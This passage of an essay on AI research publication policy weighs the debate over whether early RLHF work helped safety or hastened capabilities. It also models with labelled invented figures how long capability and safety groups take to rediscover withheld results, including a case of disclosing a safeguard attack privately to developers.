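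Scores measured before publication also can't show what other people will do with a method several years later. Researchers still disagree about the effects of the best-known safety method, even in hindsight.

### Did publishing RLHF help safety?

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post by a researcher who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, argues that the early work did more good than harm. Safety researchers needed a working basic method before they could productively study harder problems, such as how to supervise a model when people can't judge its answers. RLHF also supplied technical components for later proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge.

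On this view, the work sped up AI only slightly. Companies could have gotten much of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Avoiding the work might even have backfired, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then increased their investment more abruptly. The researcher's self-described wild guess was that this work and some early language-model training had together brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

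A critic in the comments thought this was far too low and pointed to ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The critic saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The researcher replied that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3.

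They disagreed less once they compared numbers. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. The researcher accepted that this increase might bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and estimated that such AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

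The evidence on whether simpler training could have replaced RLHF is thin. OpenAI had released one model trained on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and then a successor trained with RLHF. The researcher considered the difference modest, while another commenter who had tried the older model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. The models may have differed in other ways. In early 2023 the critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as an example of what happened without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". That example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

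Another objection was that if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work did little good as well as little harm. The researcher answered that it still matters when and how people develop a method. This is right, but the good and the harm needn't be equal. Companies with strong commercial reasons might have found the method within a year, while safety researchers without their resources might have taken much longer.

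The critic makes a good case that RLHF mattered commercially. Still, if on net it brought advanced AI forward by a few weeks, that is a fairly small harm compared with the benefit of a method that safety researchers could build on and criticise for years. Someone who takes the risk of a dangerous race more seriously could reasonably disagree.

A typical publication clause would have made little difference to RLHF either way. OpenAI published its first RLHF work in 2017, so a six-month hold would have ended more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. To prevent ChatGPT's effect on investment, a reviewer would have had to foresee the product and keep the method secret for years, including from people trying to fix the method's faults.

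### Comparing the two delays

The earlier rediscovery calculation also applies to safety researchers. As before, ten capability groups have a combined rate of 3 discoveries a year, so the first of them finds a withheld result after four months on average. Suppose that four safety groups are also looking for it, each at a rate of 0.25 a year. Their combined rate is 1 a year, so the first of them finds it after twelve months on average. These figures are again invented. Suppose for now that capability and safety groups don't tell each other what they find.

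Let $D_c$ be the delay to capability work and $D_s$ the delay to safety work. If the funder gains a value of $v$ from each month of capability delay and loses $w$ from each month of safety delay, withholding pays when

$$vD_c > wD_s, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{v}{w} > \frac{D_s}{D_c}$$

With no end date, the threshold is 12 divided by 4. Withholding then pays only if a month's delay to capability is worth more than three times a month's delay to safety. Other conditions give quite different thresholds:

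| What happens to the result | Capability delay | Safety delay | Threshold for *v*/*w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder withholds it with no end date | 4.0 months | 12.0 months | 3.0 |
| The team publishes after six months | 3.1 months | 4.7 months | 1.5 |
| The team publishes after two months | 1.6 months | 1.8 months | 1.2 |
| Vetted safety groups get it after two months, and the public never does | 4.0 months | 1.8 months | 0.5 |
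| The funder withholds it, but the first group to rediscover it publishes | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 1.0 |

If the team holds a result for two or six months before publishing, the average delay is shorter than the hold because someone else may find the result before the hold ends. A six-month hold delays capability groups by only about three months on average.

A permanent veto delays safety researchers for a long time because they are slow to find the result themselves. During a two-month hold, neither side has much time to rediscover it, so both are delayed by nearly the same amount. Making a six-month hold permanent adds less than one month to capability groups' average wait, but more than seven months to safety groups' average wait.

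Sharing the result with vetted safety groups after two months lowers the threshold to about 0.5, so withholding can be worthwhile even if a month of safety delay matters more than a month of capability delay. Leaks change the threshold very little. If the funder shares the result with twenty recipients who each leak at a rate of 0.05 a year, as in the earlier example, the capability delay falls to 3.4 months and the threshold still rounds to 0.5.

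The model is much more sensitive to who gets left out. If half of the useful safety work would come from people outside the channel, who still wait twelve months, the average safety delay rises to about seven months and the threshold to 1.7. The mouse study suggests this is a realistic worry, since most of the new research there came from newcomers. A funder would probably gain more by admitting unfamiliar researchers quickly than by trying to eliminate every leak.

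If the first group to rediscover the result publishes it, the two rates add up to 4 a year and everyone waits three months. Safety researchers then benefit from the capability groups' faster search. Withholding therefore delays safety research least when other laboratories publish freely, and most when they keep their discoveries secret, as leading AI companies increasingly do.

Uncertainty about the safety groups' rate of discovery raises the threshold. If their combined rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 a year, the average rate is still 1, but the expected wait is sixteen months and the threshold for a permanent veto is four. A funder usually knows little about how soon four small groups will find something, so such a calculation is not accurate to two decimal places.

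The value of a month is even harder to estimate, because it depends on whether developers are repairing their models in the meantime and whether any safety group is ready to use the result. A reviewer should be able to name the people who will use the time. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the benefit, so a condition can pass the test and still do too little good to justify reviewing papers and deterring applicants.

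### Three results under the model

Suppose a team finds a way to train large models with 20% less computing power. Capability groups benefit directly, while safety researchers get somewhat cheaper experiments. If a month's capability delay is worth ten times a month's safety delay, that ratio easily exceeds the threshold of three for a permanent veto. But companies constantly search for such savings, so they might find this one in two months rather than four, and some may already be using it in secret. The threshold would then rise to six, which is still below ten, but the veto would delay capability work by only two months. It might also stop a student from publishing a paper and lead the university to refuse the grant. A short hold is easier to defend, and a funder seriously worried about efficiency gains would do better not to fund the project.

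An attack on safeguards is different because a funder can allow the warning to be published without the recipe. The hypothetical team could announce its finding in general terms and send developers the recipe privately. Attackers would also learn from the announcement where to look. If this raised their combined rate of discovery from 3 to 4.5 a year, they would find the recipe after 2.7 months instead of four. Withholding it would still give developers those 2.7 months to repair their models, with little harm to safety research.

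The calculation is less favourable if AI agents can search for the edit automatically. At a rate of 12 a year, attackers would need only a month, and a developer that takes three months to test a repair would be too late. The team should therefore send the recipe to developers before making any announcement. It should also give the recipe to a few critics who don't work for those companies, because outsiders can't check a claim they know only in general terms. A fixed date for full publication would let everyone else check it later. Developers can't force a repair on people who have already downloaded the weights, so in that case the argument for a long hold depends mainly on how much harm the delay itself prevents.

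The ratio of delays isn't enough by itself to decide whether to withhold research. Suppose that, without publication, safety groups would take one year to find a method for seeing what happens inside a neural network, and capability groups would take two, perhaps because they have little interest in it. The threshold is then 0.5, so withholding is justified only if delaying capability groups by a month is worth at least half as much as a month of safety research. If capability groups have little use for the method, delaying them might be worth only a tenth as much, and the funder should allow publication. Interpretability researchers also need other people to test their tools on different models, and a list of approved recipients can't include a student who hasn't yet discovered that the method is useful. If the team also used the method to find a faster way to train models, a reviewer could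 treat that finding as an efficiency gain and let the team publish the rest.
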